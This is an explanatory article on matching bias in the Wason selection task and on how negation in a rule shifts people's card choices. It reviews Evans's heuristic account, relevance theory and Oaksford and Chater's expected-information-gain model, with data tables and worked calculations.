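# Matching bias: how people and language models handle negation in rules and instructions

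## The four-card task and the matching effect

Matching bias is the tendency to select the items that a rule or instruction names, whether or not it negates them. When asked to check the rule that a card with an A on it has a 3 on the back, many people turn over the A and the 3. Many turn over the same two cards when the rule is that a card with an A does not have a 3 on the back, although the "not" changes which number matters. Jonathan Evans, a British psychologist, first published the effect in 1972, the year he completed a doctorate under Peter Wason. His 1998 review, *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning*, describes it as a tendency to see a case as relevant when its wording matches that of the rule. That description favours one of several explanations, but experimenters can measure the behaviour without choosing between them. Much of this measurement uses the four-card task, a puzzle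 Wason devised in 1966. Researchers have since given the task to language models too, for instance in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*.

### The task and Wason's explanation

Each card in the puzzle has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards lie on the table, showing A, B, 3 and 4. The rule is that if a card has the letter A, then it has the number 3, or "if A then 3" for short. A rule of this form is called a conditional. Its "if" part is the antecedent and its "then" part is the consequent. The task is to pick exactly those cards that one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

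The right answer is the A and the 4. Only a card that combines an A with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. The A might have such a number on its back, and the 4 might have an A. These two are the falsifying cards, because the A makes the antecedent true and the 4 makes the consequent false. The B doesn't need to be turned, because the rule makes no claim about cards without an A. The 3 doesn't need to be turned either, though people mistakenly choose it. It fits the rule whatever letter is on its back, since the rule doesn't reserve the 3 for cards with an A. Some people may read the rule as working in both directions, so that a 3 also requires an A. On that reading, a card with a B and a 3 would break the rule too, so one would have to turn all four cards, and A and 3 would still be the wrong answer.

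Fewer than 10% of people usually solve the task, according to Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008) in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*. Wason's early version used a rule about vowels and even numbers. Five of 128 students solved it, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, while 46% turned the vowel and the even number and 33% turned only the vowel. Manktelow (1979), in *The Role of Content in Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis that Evans supervised, pooled the first choices of 369 people from ten papers. In terms of the A and 3 example, 39% chose the A and the 3, about 26% chose only the A, 9% chose the A and the 4, and another 9% chose the A, the 3 and the 4.

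Wason attributed the error to what is now called confirmation bias, the tendency to select cases that would agree with a rule. On this account, people turn the A and the 3 because finding an A and a 3 on the same card would support the rule, and they neglect the 4 because it could only refute the rule. In 1970 Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird developed this idea into a theory with three levels of insight. People without insight look only for cards that could prove the rule true. They choose the A and the 3 if they think the rule works in both directions, and only the A if they do not. People with partial insight see that they should also look for refutation, so they add the 4. People with complete insight realise that only refutation matters, so they choose the A and the 4.

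Manktelow recounts that Wason's attempts to teach this insight had modest results. In one experiment from 1968, Wason asked people what on the other side of each visible card would make the rule false. When they repeated the task, eight of them chose the card equivalent to the 4, up from five, which was no significant gain over a group that had simply repeated the task. In a companion experiment, people first judged complete cards with both sides in view. All of them correctly identified the combination that broke the rule, but they then did no better at the four-card task than people without this preparation. Ignorance of what would falsify the rule was therefore at most part of the obstacle. The results were consistent with the view that people know what a counterexample looks like but do not look for one.

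### Adding "not" to the rule

The A and the 3 are the cards that could confirm the rule "if A then 3", but they are also the letter and the number mentioned in the rule. Someone seeking confirmation and someone picking the cards mentioned would turn over the same two, so experiments that use only this rule cannot distinguish between them.

The negations paradigm separates them by keeping the cards the same and putting "not" in the rule's antecedent, its consequent, both or neither, which gives four rules. In all four, the A and the 3 are the named cards and the B and the 4 are the unnamed ones, but each card's logical role changes with the negations. The table gives the choices of three ideal responders. The logical responder turns the cards that could falsify the rule, the confirming responder turns the cards that make the antecedent or the consequent true, and the matching responder turns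 the named cards.

| Rule | Logical | Confirming | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | A, 4 | A, 3 | A, 3 |
| If A then not 3 | A, 3 | A, 4 | A, 3 |
| If not A then 3 | B, 4 | B, 3 | A, 3 |
| If not A then not 3 | B, 3 | B, 4 | A, 3 |

A card breaks the rule "if A then not 3" by having both an A and a 3, so the A and the 3 are the right cards to turn. A person who ignores the "not" and picks the two named cards also answers correctly. A correct answer on this rule is therefore poor evidence of logical reasoning, just as the wrong answer on "if A then 3" is poor evidence of a wish to confirm. With a "not" in the antecedent, as in "if not A then 3", someone reasoning logically, someone trying to confirm the rule and someone picking the named cards would each choose a different pair.

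Evans arrived at this design through a different task. In the 1972 experiment, as Manktelow describes it, people were given all four kinds of rule, phrased in terms of coloured shapes, and had to construct cases that would make each rule true and cases that would make it false. Almost everyone built the case with a true antecedent and a true consequent to verify the rule, and the great majority built the case with a true antecedent and a false consequent to falsify it. Surprisingly, people usually left out cases with a false antecedent when the antecedent was affirmative but built them when it was negated. In the equivalent rules with letters and numbers, they ignored the B under "if A then 3" but used the A under "if not A then 3", and some wrongly offered A with 3 as a case that breaks the second rule. They tended to leave out cases that did not match the items in the rule, a tendency Evans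 called matching bias. Three years later, Evans gave people ready-made cases to classify as true, false or irrelevant, and the results were almost identical, so the effect did not depend on people constructing the cases themselves.

The same tendency makes some falsifying cases easier to find than others. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* gives an example with letters and shapes. People find it relatively easy to construct a case that falsifies "if there is an H then there is not a circle", because they only need an H with a circle. They find it harder to falsify "if there is an H then there is a circle", because they need an H with a shape the rule doesn't mention.

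Evans and Lynch (1973), in *Matching Bias in the Selection Task*, then tested the four rules with Wason's cards. They reasoned that when a negation reverses what a card would show about the rule, people who are trying to confirm the rule should change their choices, while people who are matching should still choose the same cards. They found significant matching on four independent measures. Once they had cancelled out the matching, they found no sign of an overall bias towards verifying the rule, and the logically correct cards were the most frequent choices. This was a problem for Wason's account, because the apparent search for confirmation had appeared only where confirming and matching lead to the same choices.

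Wason and Evans followed this up in 1975 with 24 people who each did two rules, of the form "if A then 3" and "if A then not 3", and wrote down their reasons. As Manktelow reports, nobody picked the falsifying pair of cards on the affirmative rule, and 12 picked the confirming pair. On the negated rule, 15 picked the falsifying pair and nobody picked the confirming one. Eleven people mentioned falsification when they explained their choices on the negated rule, compared with four on the affirmative rule. Doing the negated rule first did not help with the affirmative one. The theory of insight could explain these results only if people had complete insight on the negated rule and lost it on the affirmative rule, which ought to be easier because it contains no negation. It seems much more likely that many of them got the negated rule right for a reason unconnected with falsification.

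### The matching index

A matching index measures the size of the effect. For each of the four rules, researchers subtract the share of people who chose the unnamed card from the share who chose the named card, then average the four differences. They compute one index for the letters and one for the numbers, and each can run from −1 to 1.

The matching responder always turns the 3 and never the 4, so scores 1 on the numbers. Going down the table, the logical responder turns the 4, the 3, the 4 and the 3, which gives differences of −1, 1, −1 and 1 and an index of 0. For the confirming responder the signs are reversed, and the index is again 0. On the letters, both turn the A twice and the B twice, so they also score 0, while the matching responder scores 1. Someone who turns every card or picks at random also scores 0 on average. These scores depend on using all four rules. On "if A then 3"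 alone, the confirming responder would score 1 on both letters and numbers and appear to be matching perfectly. In some studies, each person does all four rules and the researchers sum the differences instead of averaging them. Those indices run from −4 to 4, and dividing by four makes them comparable with the averaged ones.

Data from Experiment 1 of Stahl and colleagues illustrate the calculation. The experiment was a short online logic test with feedback, offered in English and German. A program randomly assigned each person one rule and chose its letter and number at random, so "A" and "3" here stand for whichever letter and number the rule named. The researchers excluded people who knew the puzzle or a similar one, reported poor command of the language, admitted to not answering carefully, or used an internet address from which an answer had already been sent. That left 1,326 people: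 336 with "if A then 3", 300 with "if A then not 3", 341 with "if not A then 3" and 349 with "if not A then not 3". Volunteers for an online logic test are not a representative sample of the public, and these worked unsupervised, but the random assignment makes the comparison between rules fair.

Stahl and colleagues use p for the whole antecedent and q for the whole consequent, including any "not". Under "if A then not 3", their q is "not 3" and the q card is the 4, which the rule doesn't name. To show the matching effect, their counts have to be regrouped by whether the rule names the card. The percentages of people who chose each card, grouped this way, are as follows.

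| Rule | A (named) | B (unnamed) | 3 (named) | 4 (unnamed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 72 | 17 | 50 | 19 |
| If A then not 3 | 77 | 13 | 56 | 18 |
| If not A then 3 | 33 | 63 | 45 | 33 |
| If not A then not 3 | 40 | 52 | 50 | 33 |

In every group, whatever the rule, about half of the people chose the 3 and no more than a third chose the 4. Before rounding, the differences between the two are 31.5, 38.3, 12.3 and 16.9 percentage points. Their average, 24.8, gives an index of .25 for the numbers. The same calculation gives .19 for the letters. Both indices are far too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size (t = 12.33 and t = 7.57).

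Under the two rules that begin "if not A", more people chose the B than the A, which is consistent with matching. The B makes "not A" true, so both logic and a wish to confirm the rule would lead people to choose it. Matching predicts only that this preference will be weaker than the preference for the A under the other two rules. The preferred letter led by 55 and 64 points when it appeared in the rule, but by only 30 and 12 points when it did not. Averaging over the four rules cancels the preference for a true antecedent and leaves the effect of matching.

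One can also hold the logical role of a card fixed and compare how often people choose it when the rule names it and when the rule does not. According to Stahl and colleagues, the classic result, which several studies have replicated since 1973, is that people choose each kind of card more often when it is named. They found this effect for all four kinds in their own Experiment 1. On average, 75% of people chose the card that made the antecedent true when the rule named it, and 57% when it did not. The figures were 36% and 15% for the card that made the antecedent false, 48% and 25% for the card that made the consequent true, and 53% and 26% for the card that made the consequent false, which people are well known for neglecting.

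An index of .25 could arise if a quarter of participants matched perfectly and the rest were indifferent, or if nearly everyone leaned slightly towards the named number, so it does not measure how many people matched. Because each person saw only one rule, these data also cannot show which individuals matched throughout.

Testing only one rule can mislead, as the shares of fully correct answers (both falsifying cards and no others) show. On "if A then 3", 12 of 336 people answered correctly, or just under 4%. On "if A then not 3", the only one of the four rules that names both correct cards, 124 of 300 did, or 41%. Negation as such did not improve people's reasoning, since the shares on the other two rules were only 12% for "if not A then 3" and 8% for "if not A then not 3".

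Choices on the same two rules count against confirmation bias as the explanation. On "if A then 3", 105 of the 336 people chose exactly the confirming pair, the A and the 3. If a search for confirmation had produced those choices, a similar share should have chosen the A and the 4 on "if A then not 3", but only 10 of 300 people did. The totals for the number cards also count against it. With matching averaged out, about 37% of people chose the card that made the consequent true and about 40% chose the card that made it false. People who always sought confirmation would produce 100% and 0%, and people who always chose logically would produce 0% and 100%. The near tie differs a little from Evans and Lynch's summary, which reported more choices of the logically correct cards. In Experiment 1, those cards had a clear lead only among the letters, where the logical choice and the confirming choice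 are the same card.

Some people may still try to confirm the rule. A near tie in the totals could also come from a mixture of people who do and people who do not, and the results for rules with a negated antecedent suggest a mixture. For these rules, matching, confirming and falsifying each predict a different pair of cards. On "if not A then 3", 42 people turned exactly the named pair, 42 the falsifying pair and 37 the confirming pair. On "if not A then not 3", the counts were 64, 29 and 53. The most common single answer to "if not A then 3" was the B alone, which 79 people chose. A person who matched would not have turned the B, but Wason and Johnson-Laird expected this answer from someone who seeks only to confirm and does not take the rule to work in both directions.

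## The view that named items simply seem relevant

Someone who hears "it isn't raining" thinks about rain, because rain is still the topic of the sentence. Few listeners go on to picture snow or fog. Evans used this feature of language to explain matching. "Not 3" is still about 3, so when someone has just read "if A then not 3", the 3 on the table stands out and the 4 does not. People then turn over the cards that seem relevant. On this view, they choose before they apply any logic, so they are neither trying to confirm the rule nor making a mistake in logic.

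### Two heuristics

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, summarise the version Evans gave in the 1980s. In that version, two heuristics, or mental shortcuts, steer attention before conscious thought begins. The first responds to the word "if" and directs attention to the antecedent. A speaker who says "if" invites the listener to suppose something, and the cases where it holds then seem to be the ones that matter.

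The second, the not-heuristic, is more general. It directs attention to the topic of a sentence, and adding a "not" leaves the topic unchanged. Ball, Lucas and Phillips (2005), in *Eye-Movements and Reasoning*, connect it with conversation, where people use negatives mostly to deny something a listener might suppose and only rarely to give new information. For example, people say "the train isn't late" to someone who might expect it to be late.

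Together, the heuristics make different predictions for letters and numbers. Under a rule that begins "if A", both favour the A. Under one that begins "if not A", the "if" heuristic favours the B, which makes the antecedent true, while the "not" heuristic favours the A, so choices should be split between the two. The "if" heuristic doesn't apply to the numbers, which belong to the consequent, so people should choose the 3 more often than the other number under all four rules. The counts from the first experiment by Stahl and colleagues fit this pattern, although we must also assume that the "if" heuristic is stronger than the "not" heuristic to explain why people still chose the B more often than the A under "if not A".

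If the not-heuristic applies to sentences in general, matching should also occur without an "if". Ball and colleagues list several other wordings that produce it, including "A only if 3" and "there is not both an A and a 3".

The account also implies that people judge each card separately, so whether the 3 seems relevant should not depend on what a person has decided about the A. Theories on which people look for a particular combination, such as an A with a 3, imply instead that choices come in pairs. Under "if A then not 3", 77% of the people in the same experiment chose the A and 56% chose the 3, while 87% left the B alone and 82% left the 4. If these were four independent decisions, 31% of people (0.77 × 0.56 × 0.87 × 0.82) should have chosen exactly the A and the 3, but 41% did. The excess is evidence against independence, though not decisive. If some people match strongly and others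 pick almost at random, the A and the 3 will be chosen together more often than independence predicts in the pooled figures, even if each person judges the cards one by one.

### From a quick response to a two-stage theory

Evans placed the heuristics inside a wider two-stage theory of reasoning, the heuristic-analytic theory. In the first stage, unconscious heuristics pick out the parts of a problem that seem relevant. In the second, people consciously analyze those parts and normally reach an inference or a judgment. Evans treated the four-card task as an exception, arguing in a 1984 paper that people's choices of cards came entirely from the first stage.

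People evidently do think about the cards, but Evans argued in the 1990s that they are then justifying a choice they have already made. This would explain why the people Wason and Evans tested in 1975 mentioned falsification more often when explaining their choices under "if A then not 3" than under "if A then 3". If the explanation comes after the choice, people will use whichever justification fits the rule, and a correct explanation is not evidence that they understood the problem beforehand.

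Sperber and colleagues found it puzzling that the two stages should always agree. If people really analyse the cards that attract them, the analysis should change their minds at least sometimes. Later versions of the theory allow the second stage to check the quick response and replace it, although often it only finds reasons for that response.

### Spelling out the negation on the cards

The most direct test of the account keeps the rule the same and rewrites the cards. In the usual task, a card showing B is a case of "not A" but doesn't mention A, which psychologists call implicit negation. The test instead uses explicit negation, with a card that reads "a letter which is not A". This card mentions A, so it is as close to the topic of the rule as the A card is. If matching comes from the topic, the A card should lose its advantage and the matching index should fall to zero.

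Evans found in 1983 that explicit negation markedly reduced matching when people classified ready-made cases. Evans, Clibbens and Rood (1996), in *The Role of Implicit and Explicit Negation in Conditional Reasoning Bias*, repeated that result with three forms of conditional, then tested explicit negation on the four-card task in two further experiments. Stahl and colleagues give details of the last, Experiment 3, in which nursing students at the University of Plymouth who were attending psychology courses each did four tasks. With implicit negation, the index summed over the four tasks was .73 for the letters and 1.33 for the numbers, or .18 and .33 per task. These are close to the .19 and .25 that Stahl and colleagues later found among internet volunteers. The 32 participants who received explicit negation showed no significant matching.

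Rival theories gave no reason to expect this. Most of them explain the effect by how people interpret the rule, how they test it, or how common they think the named items are. Changing the wording on the cards affects none of these. The result was therefore a success for Evans, who had predicted it.

The effect of the explicit wording on people's thinking is less clear. Evans, Clibbens and Rood found that it did not raise the number of correct answers. If people were ready to reason well and had merely failed to notice the 4, drawing attention to it should have helped them. This result is compatible with the account, because a card can seem relevant to people who don't understand it. But the index is also limited here, because with explicit negation all four cards mention the A or the 3. A person who turned every card that mentioned either one would turn all four and score zero. So the experiment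 may have removed the opportunity to match without weakening the tendency.

The experiment also had just 32 participants, so it could reliably detect only medium or larger effects. A much larger study has since found that explicit negation reduces matching but does not eliminate it.

In 1998, however, the case for this view looked strong. Evans concluded in *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning* that the bias depended almost entirely on implicit negation, and that most theories failed to explain at least some of the main findings. The theories that did best held that a "not" affects how people treat the item next to it and leaves the rest of their reasoning alone. These included Evans's own theory and the processing-negations account, which attributes the bias to difficulty in recognising that a B is a case of "not A". Results with explicit cards can't distinguish between these two theories,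 because the words "a letter which is not A" both mention the A and spare the reader from having to work out that a B is "not A".

In the same review, Evans acknowledged that he could not say why realistic content generally suppresses matching. Ball and colleagues describe an example from 1972, in which people played postal workers and checked the rule that a sealed letter must have a 50 lire stamp. Of 24 people, 21 correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a 40 lire stamp, but only 2 of 24 chose correctly with letters and numbers. The rule doesn't mention a 40 lire stamp, so neither heuristic picks it out. Evans and David Over had proposed in 1996 that relevance also depends on goals, and that people attend to any card that might reveal a loss to them, such as unpaid postage. This is plausible, but it makes "relevance" a much looser notion. An account based on the words of the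 rule makes definite predictions about which cards people will choose, but one based on goals needs a separate judgment for each story about what the people in it would mind.

### Where people look before they choose

If the heuristics select the cards and conscious thought then justifies the selection, people should spend longer on the cards they choose than on the ones they reject. Ball and colleagues recount how researchers tried to show this. In 1987 Evans and two colleagues had people decide about each card on a computer and recorded the order of their decisions. People decided about the named cards first, and they tended to select the cards they decided about early. But they may have simply preferred to register a "yes" before a "no".

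In 1996 Evans asked people to hold the mouse pointer over whichever card they were thinking about, and to click on a card to select it. The pointer spent more time over selected cards. Roberts (1998), in *Inspection Times and the Selection Task*, challenged this with five experiments. People may pause over a card just before they click on it, which adds time only to selected cards because rejecting a card required no click. Roberts varied the number of such distortions in the task. The difference in time grew with the number of distortions and disappeared when there were none.

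Eye-tracking avoids the problem because people don't have to move a pointer to show what they are thinking about. In 2003, Ball and three colleagues published three eye-tracking experiments designed to exclude the distortions Roberts had identified. In each experiment, people looked longer at the cards they selected. The 2005 study extended this to everyday rules. In it, 43 students at Lancaster University did four tasks with rules such as one that allows only people over 18 to drink alcohol. They had to answer "yes" or "no" for every card, so rejecting a card took as much action as selecting it. On average, they looked at a selected card for 4.14 seconds and a rejected one for 3.62 seconds, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). They also fixed their eyes on selected cards more often, 13.5 times compared with 12.05.

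Ball and colleagues argue that only the heuristic-analytic theory predicted this result. The theory of mental models holds that people reason by imagining the possibilities a rule allows. If so, they would consider some cards carefully and then reject them, which would weaken any link between looking at a card and selecting it. If people estimate how informative each card would be, the estimate should take about as long for a card they reject as for one they select.

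The gap was only half a second, though, and people looked at each rejected card for more than three and a half seconds, which was ample time to read and think about the two items of information on it. None of the four rules contained a "not". The experiment linked looking with choosing, but it could not show that naming a card makes people look at it. People might look longer at a card because they are inclined to choose it.

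A further result in the 2003 data went against the idea of pure justification. Evans and Ball (2010) reanalysed the data in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?* and compared the named cards with one another. People had looked at these cards for roughly equal lengths of time, but how often they selected each one depended strongly on its logical role. The "if" heuristic, which favours the A when it makes the antecedent true, does not easily explain this difference, because it is supposed to work by directing attention, and attention was about equal. Evans and Ball concluded that attention is necessary but not sufficient for selecting a card, and that reasoning also affects the choice. This was a considerable change from Evans's view in 1984.

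### Quick answers that feel right

If the second stage can overrule the first, the theory has to explain why it rarely does. In one experiment, 104 people decided about one card at a time. They gave a fast, intuitive answer, rated how right it felt, and then had as long as they liked to reconsider. They selected named cards faster than they gave other answers, and these selections felt more right to them. They also spent less time reconsidering these selections and were less likely to change them.

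This suggests that an answer that comes easily produces a feeling of rightness, and that people take this feeling as a sign that they needn't check the answer. Matching would then persist even among people who are capable of seeing the mistake, because nothing prompts them to look for one. The timing is hard to reconcile with theories that people choose the named cards through laborious reasoning, but it doesn't rule out a quick inference, since easy inferences presumably feel right too.

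### Relevance as effect and effort

Sperber and colleagues accept that people choose the cards that seem relevant, but argue that the sense of relevance comes from inference, most of it unconscious. They draw on Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's general theory of communication, in which information is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Listeners work out the consequences of a remark, easiest first, and stop when they have found enough to make the remark worth hearing. In the four-card task, people do this with the rule and then choose the cards that would test the consequence they stopped at. The table shows three consequences and the cards that would test each one.

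| Consequence drawn from the rule | Cards under "if A then 3" | Cards under "if A then not 3" |
|---|---|---|
| If a card makes the antecedent true, it makes the consequent true | A | A |
| There are cards that make both true | A, 3 | A, 4 |
| There are no cards with a true antecedent and a false consequent | A, 4 | A, 3 |

The second consequence doesn't strictly follow from the rule, but people infer it because there would be little point in stating a rule about cards that don't exist. Under "if A then 3", this inference is easy because it involves thinking only of an A with a 3. The third consequence requires two negations, one to form the idea of an A without a 3 and another to deny that there are any. Most people stop before reaching the third, so they choose the A alone or the A and the 3.

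A "not" in the consequent changes which cases are easier to think of. The counterexample to "if A then not 3" is an A with a 3, which is easier to think of than an A without one. The second consequence now includes a negation, so it loses its advantage. People also commonly use "not" to contradict something, so they readily take the rule as a denial that any card has both an A and a 3. They test that denial by turning the A and the 3. Evans's account predicts the same choice, but here people have a sound reason for it.

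Sperber and colleagues support this reading with a 1995 experiment by Cara and Donald Broadbent. On the four-card task, 69% of people answered correctly when the rule had a negated consequent and 4% when it was affirmative, much as Evans would expect. The same people also did four standard inferences with each kind of rule, such as deciding what follows from "if A then 3" and "there is no 3". All four were answered correctly by 90% of people with the negated rule and 17% with the affirmative one. So people understood the negated rule well, at least when they had to draw conclusions from it. Part of the difference arises because people readily take "if A then 3" to also mean "if 3 then A", but seldom reverse "if A then not 3" in the same way. Sperber and colleagues also concede that people who understand a rule in one task might still treat it superficially in another.

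Their own experiments used rules without any "not". If ease of imagining a counterexample matters, making one easier to imagine in other ways should also produce more correct answers. In one experiment, 84 psychology students in Padua read about a machine that prints cards with a number on the front and a letter on the back. They had to test the claim that every card with a 6 on its front has an E on its back. Half were told that the machine had been making mistakes and the man in charge had just repaired it, so a 6 without an E would mean that the repair had failed. Half of each group read that the machine printed only a 4 or a 6 on the front and only an A or an E on the back, so the only possible counterexample was a 6 with an A. With both features, 12 of 21 people chose the correct cards, the 6 and the A. With either feature alone, 8 of 21 did, and with neither, 1 of 21 did.

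Evans's account could explain why people chose the A after reading the stories with two letters, because those stories mention the A and so make it a named item. It doesn't explain why 8 of the 21 people who read about the repair but not the two letters also chose the A, since their story never mentioned it. With only 21 people in each group, the exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast with 1 in 21 is large enough to show that people can find an unnamed card relevant when they have a reason to care about the counterexample.

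The theory is incomplete as an explanation of matching, though. Stahl and colleagues note that Sperber, Cara and Girotto spell out the argument about negation only for "if A then not 3", where matching happens to give the right answer. Under the two rules that begin "if not A", each consequence in the table would lead people to turn the B. Yet in the first experiment by Stahl and colleagues, about 15% of the people given these rules turned just the A and the 3. Unlike the three consequences, Evans's heuristics allow for those choices.

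## The view that matching choices are the informative ones

Evans disagrees with Sperber and colleagues about why people turn over the 3, but they all treat the A and the 4 as the right answer to "if A then 3". The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater dispute that answer in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994). They argue that people take the rule as a general claim about a larger set of cards, of which these four are only a sample, and choose the cards they expect to be most informative about whether the claim is true. For that purpose, the 3 is often a better choice than the 4.

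Their example is the claim that eating tripe makes people feel sick. One could test it by questioning people who have eaten tripe, people who haven't, people who feel sick or people who feel fine. The tripe eaters are the obvious choice. Someone who feels fine might have eaten tripe, which would count against the claim, but few people eat tripe, so one would learn nothing from most of these conversations. Asking people who feel sick makes more sense, because a fair number of them should have eaten tripe if it is to blame, but hardly any if it isn't. In the card task, the people who feel sick correspond to the 3 and the people who feel fine to the 4.

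### Expected information gain

In the model, a person compares two hypotheses. The first is that the rule holds, so every card with an A has a 3. The second is that letters and numbers are unrelated, so 3s are as common among the A cards as among the others. If the person gives the first hypothesis a probability of x, their uncertainty in bits is −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). This is 1 bit when the two hypotheses seem equally likely and 0 when the person is sure which is true.

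The expected information gain of a card is the person's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty they would have after turning it. The average weights the two kinds of thing that might be on the back by how likely each is.

Suppose the cards come from a large pack in which 10% have an A and 20% have a 3, whichever hypothesis is true, and that the person starts with even odds. If the rule holds, all 10 As in every 100 cards are among the 20 cards with a 3. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 2 of those 20 cards have an A. The chance of finding an A behind a 3 is therefore 0.5 if the rule holds and 0.1 if it doesn't, or 0.3 on average. Finding one would raise the probability of the rule to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.833. Of the 80 cards without a 3, none has an A if the rule holds and 8 do if it doesn't, so the chance of finding an A behind the 4 is 0 in the first case and 0.1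 in the second, or 0.05 on average.

| Card turned | Letter on the back | Chance | Probability of the rule afterwards | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0.30 | 0.833 | 0.650 |
| 3 | another letter | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.940 |
| 4 | A | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | another letter | 0.95 | 0.526 | 0.998 |

Turning the 3 reduces the average uncertainty to 0.3 × 0.650 + 0.7 × 0.940 = 0.853 bits, a gain of 0.147 bits. Turning the 4 reduces it to 0.95 × 0.998 = 0.948 bits, a gain of 0.052 bits. An A behind the 4 would settle whether the rule is true, but there probably isn't one, and finding no A is almost no evidence. Turning the 3 can't settle the question, but either result shifts the odds noticeably.

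The calculation follows Oaksford and Chater's *Optimal data selection* (2003), except that their version also allows the rule to have some exceptions, usually 10%. In the 1994 version, 3s were more common if the rule was true, which critics found odd, and turning over the B was never informative.

The revised model divides each card's information gain by the total for all four cards. It then converts the result into a probability of choosing the card, using an S-shaped curve that Hattori had fitted to earlier experiments. In this example, the model predicts that 99% of people will turn the A, 32% the 3, 14% the 4 and 10% the B. In the first experiment by Stahl and colleagues, the figures for internet volunteers were 72%, 50%, 19% and 17%. The predicted order is right, but the percentages are not especially close, which is unsurprising because the example's frequencies are invented.

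### Why a "not" changes the best card

If 20 of every 100 cards have a 3, the consequent of "if A then not 3" is true of the other 80 whether or not the rule holds. Of those 80, 10 have an A if the rule is true and 8 if letters and numbers are unrelated. These proportions are so close that turning the 4 has an expected gain of only about 0.001 bits. The 3 could now refute the rule. The probability that it has an A behind it is 0 if the rule is true and 0.1 if letters and numbers are unrelated. The 4 had the same probabilities before, so the expected gain from turning the 3 is the same 0.052 bits.

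| Card | Bits under "if A then 3" | Bits under "if A then not 3" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.610 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.001 |

The A and the 3 are the most informative cards under both rules, so a person who wanted information would choose the same cards as a person who ignored the "not". This result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If only 10% of cards had a 3, the 4 would provide even less information under "if A then not 3", about 0.0002 bits, and the 3 would still provide 0.052 bits.

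All this depends on the named items being rare, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. They defend it by arguing that language divides the world into mostly small categories. Very few things are tables or gorillas, and a word that applied to nearly everything would be of little use for prediction. A negated category is usually much larger, since most things are not tables.

Oaksford and Chater assume that a negation makes people think of plausible alternatives, which they call the contrast set, rather than everything outside the category. Someone who hears that Johnny didn't serve tea will think of other drinks, and more readily of coffee than of whisky. In 1994, Oaksford and Chater gave named categories a probability of up to 0.2 and contrast sets a probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

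Contrast sets could also explain why realistic content generally suppresses matching, which Evans admitted he could not explain. If background knowledge narrows "not tea" down to coffee, the negated category is about as rare as the named one, and the "not" no longer changes which card is more informative. In 1992 Oaksford and Keith Stenning eliminated matching with abstract materials too, by using vowels and consonants, which made it clear what a negated category referred to. But researchers can assume that "not A" is a large category where people match and a small one where they don't, so almost any result will fit the explanation unless someone measures the category's size separately.

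The upper limit of 0.5 on contrast sets changes which card the model ranks first for the rule "if not A then not 3". This rule is logically the same as "if 3 then A". If people took "not A" and "not 3" to cover every other letter and number, the model would treat the two rules identically and, with 3s at 10% and As at 20%, would rank the 3 first and the A second. With the limit, it ranks the B first, which matches the experiment by Stahl and colleagues, where the B was slightly more popular than the 3 and well ahead of the A.

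The rule "if not A then 3" causes a different problem. It can't be true without exceptions if most cards lack an A and few have a 3, just as it can't be true that all black things are ravens. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater suggested that people get round this by lowering their estimate of how common the antecedent is. They later changed their minds because of an experiment on a rule with a common antecedent and a rare consequent. After testing the rule, people sorted 50 cards into the four possible combinations, and on average they put 84% of the cards with a true antecedent among the exceptions. Allowing that many exceptions may be a sensible response to an implausible rule, but it leaves very little of the rule to test.

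### How well the model fits people's choices

The revised model fits people's choices well for rules without a "not". Oaksford and Chater collected results from 34 standard tasks with 845 participants, of whom 89% turned over the A, 62% the 3, 25% the 4 and 16% the B. In all but one task, the model's predictions differed from the actual choices by no more than chance would explain. The average frequencies it used were 22% for the antecedent and 27% for the consequent, which are low but well above the frequency of one letter in an alphabet.

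They then fitted the model to six experiments that used all four rules. When they chose the frequencies separately for each rule, the model passed in all 24 cases. The consequent's estimated frequency averaged 53% when negated and 36% when affirmative, a difference in the direction the theory requires. However, each fit used two adjustable numbers to account for four observations, so this was not a severe test. A stricter version described each experiment with three numbers: the frequency of the antecedent, the frequency of the consequent, and a fixed amount to add wherever there was a "not". Overall, that version did not fit the data. A rival model, in which people reason from mental models but are somewhat less likely to choose unnamed cards, fitted about as poorly. Oaksford and Chater prefer their own because its estimates varied less from one experiment to another and because they can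 see how to improve it.

The 1994 version also gets one part of the matching effect backwards. It scores each card on its information, and for three of the four kinds of card, the average score is higher when the rule names the card. But for the card that makes the antecedent false, the average is 0.27 when the rule names it and about 0.36 when it doesn't. Stahl and colleagues' volunteers showed the opposite pattern, choosing this card more than twice as often when the rule named it. The revised model at least allows this card to carry some information.

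It is also easier for a model to reproduce how often people choose each card than which combinations they choose. Stahl and colleagues point out that adding a "not" to the consequent typically makes people more likely to choose exactly the two falsifying cards, but not more likely to choose the falsifying number alone or in other combinations. They raise this as a problem for Evans's idea that each card attracts attention separately, and it is equally a problem for a model that gives each card its own value and its own probability of being chosen.

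In 1994, Oaksford and Chater tried to explain why people tend to choose certain cards together. If people differ in how common they think the letters and numbers are, two cards whose values in the model rise and fall together should often be chosen together. For "if A then 3" and "if not A then not 3", the model correctly predicted whether each pair of cards would be positively or negatively associated. For the two rules with a single "not", it was right for only 7 of 12 pairs, little better than chance.

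### Changing how common things are

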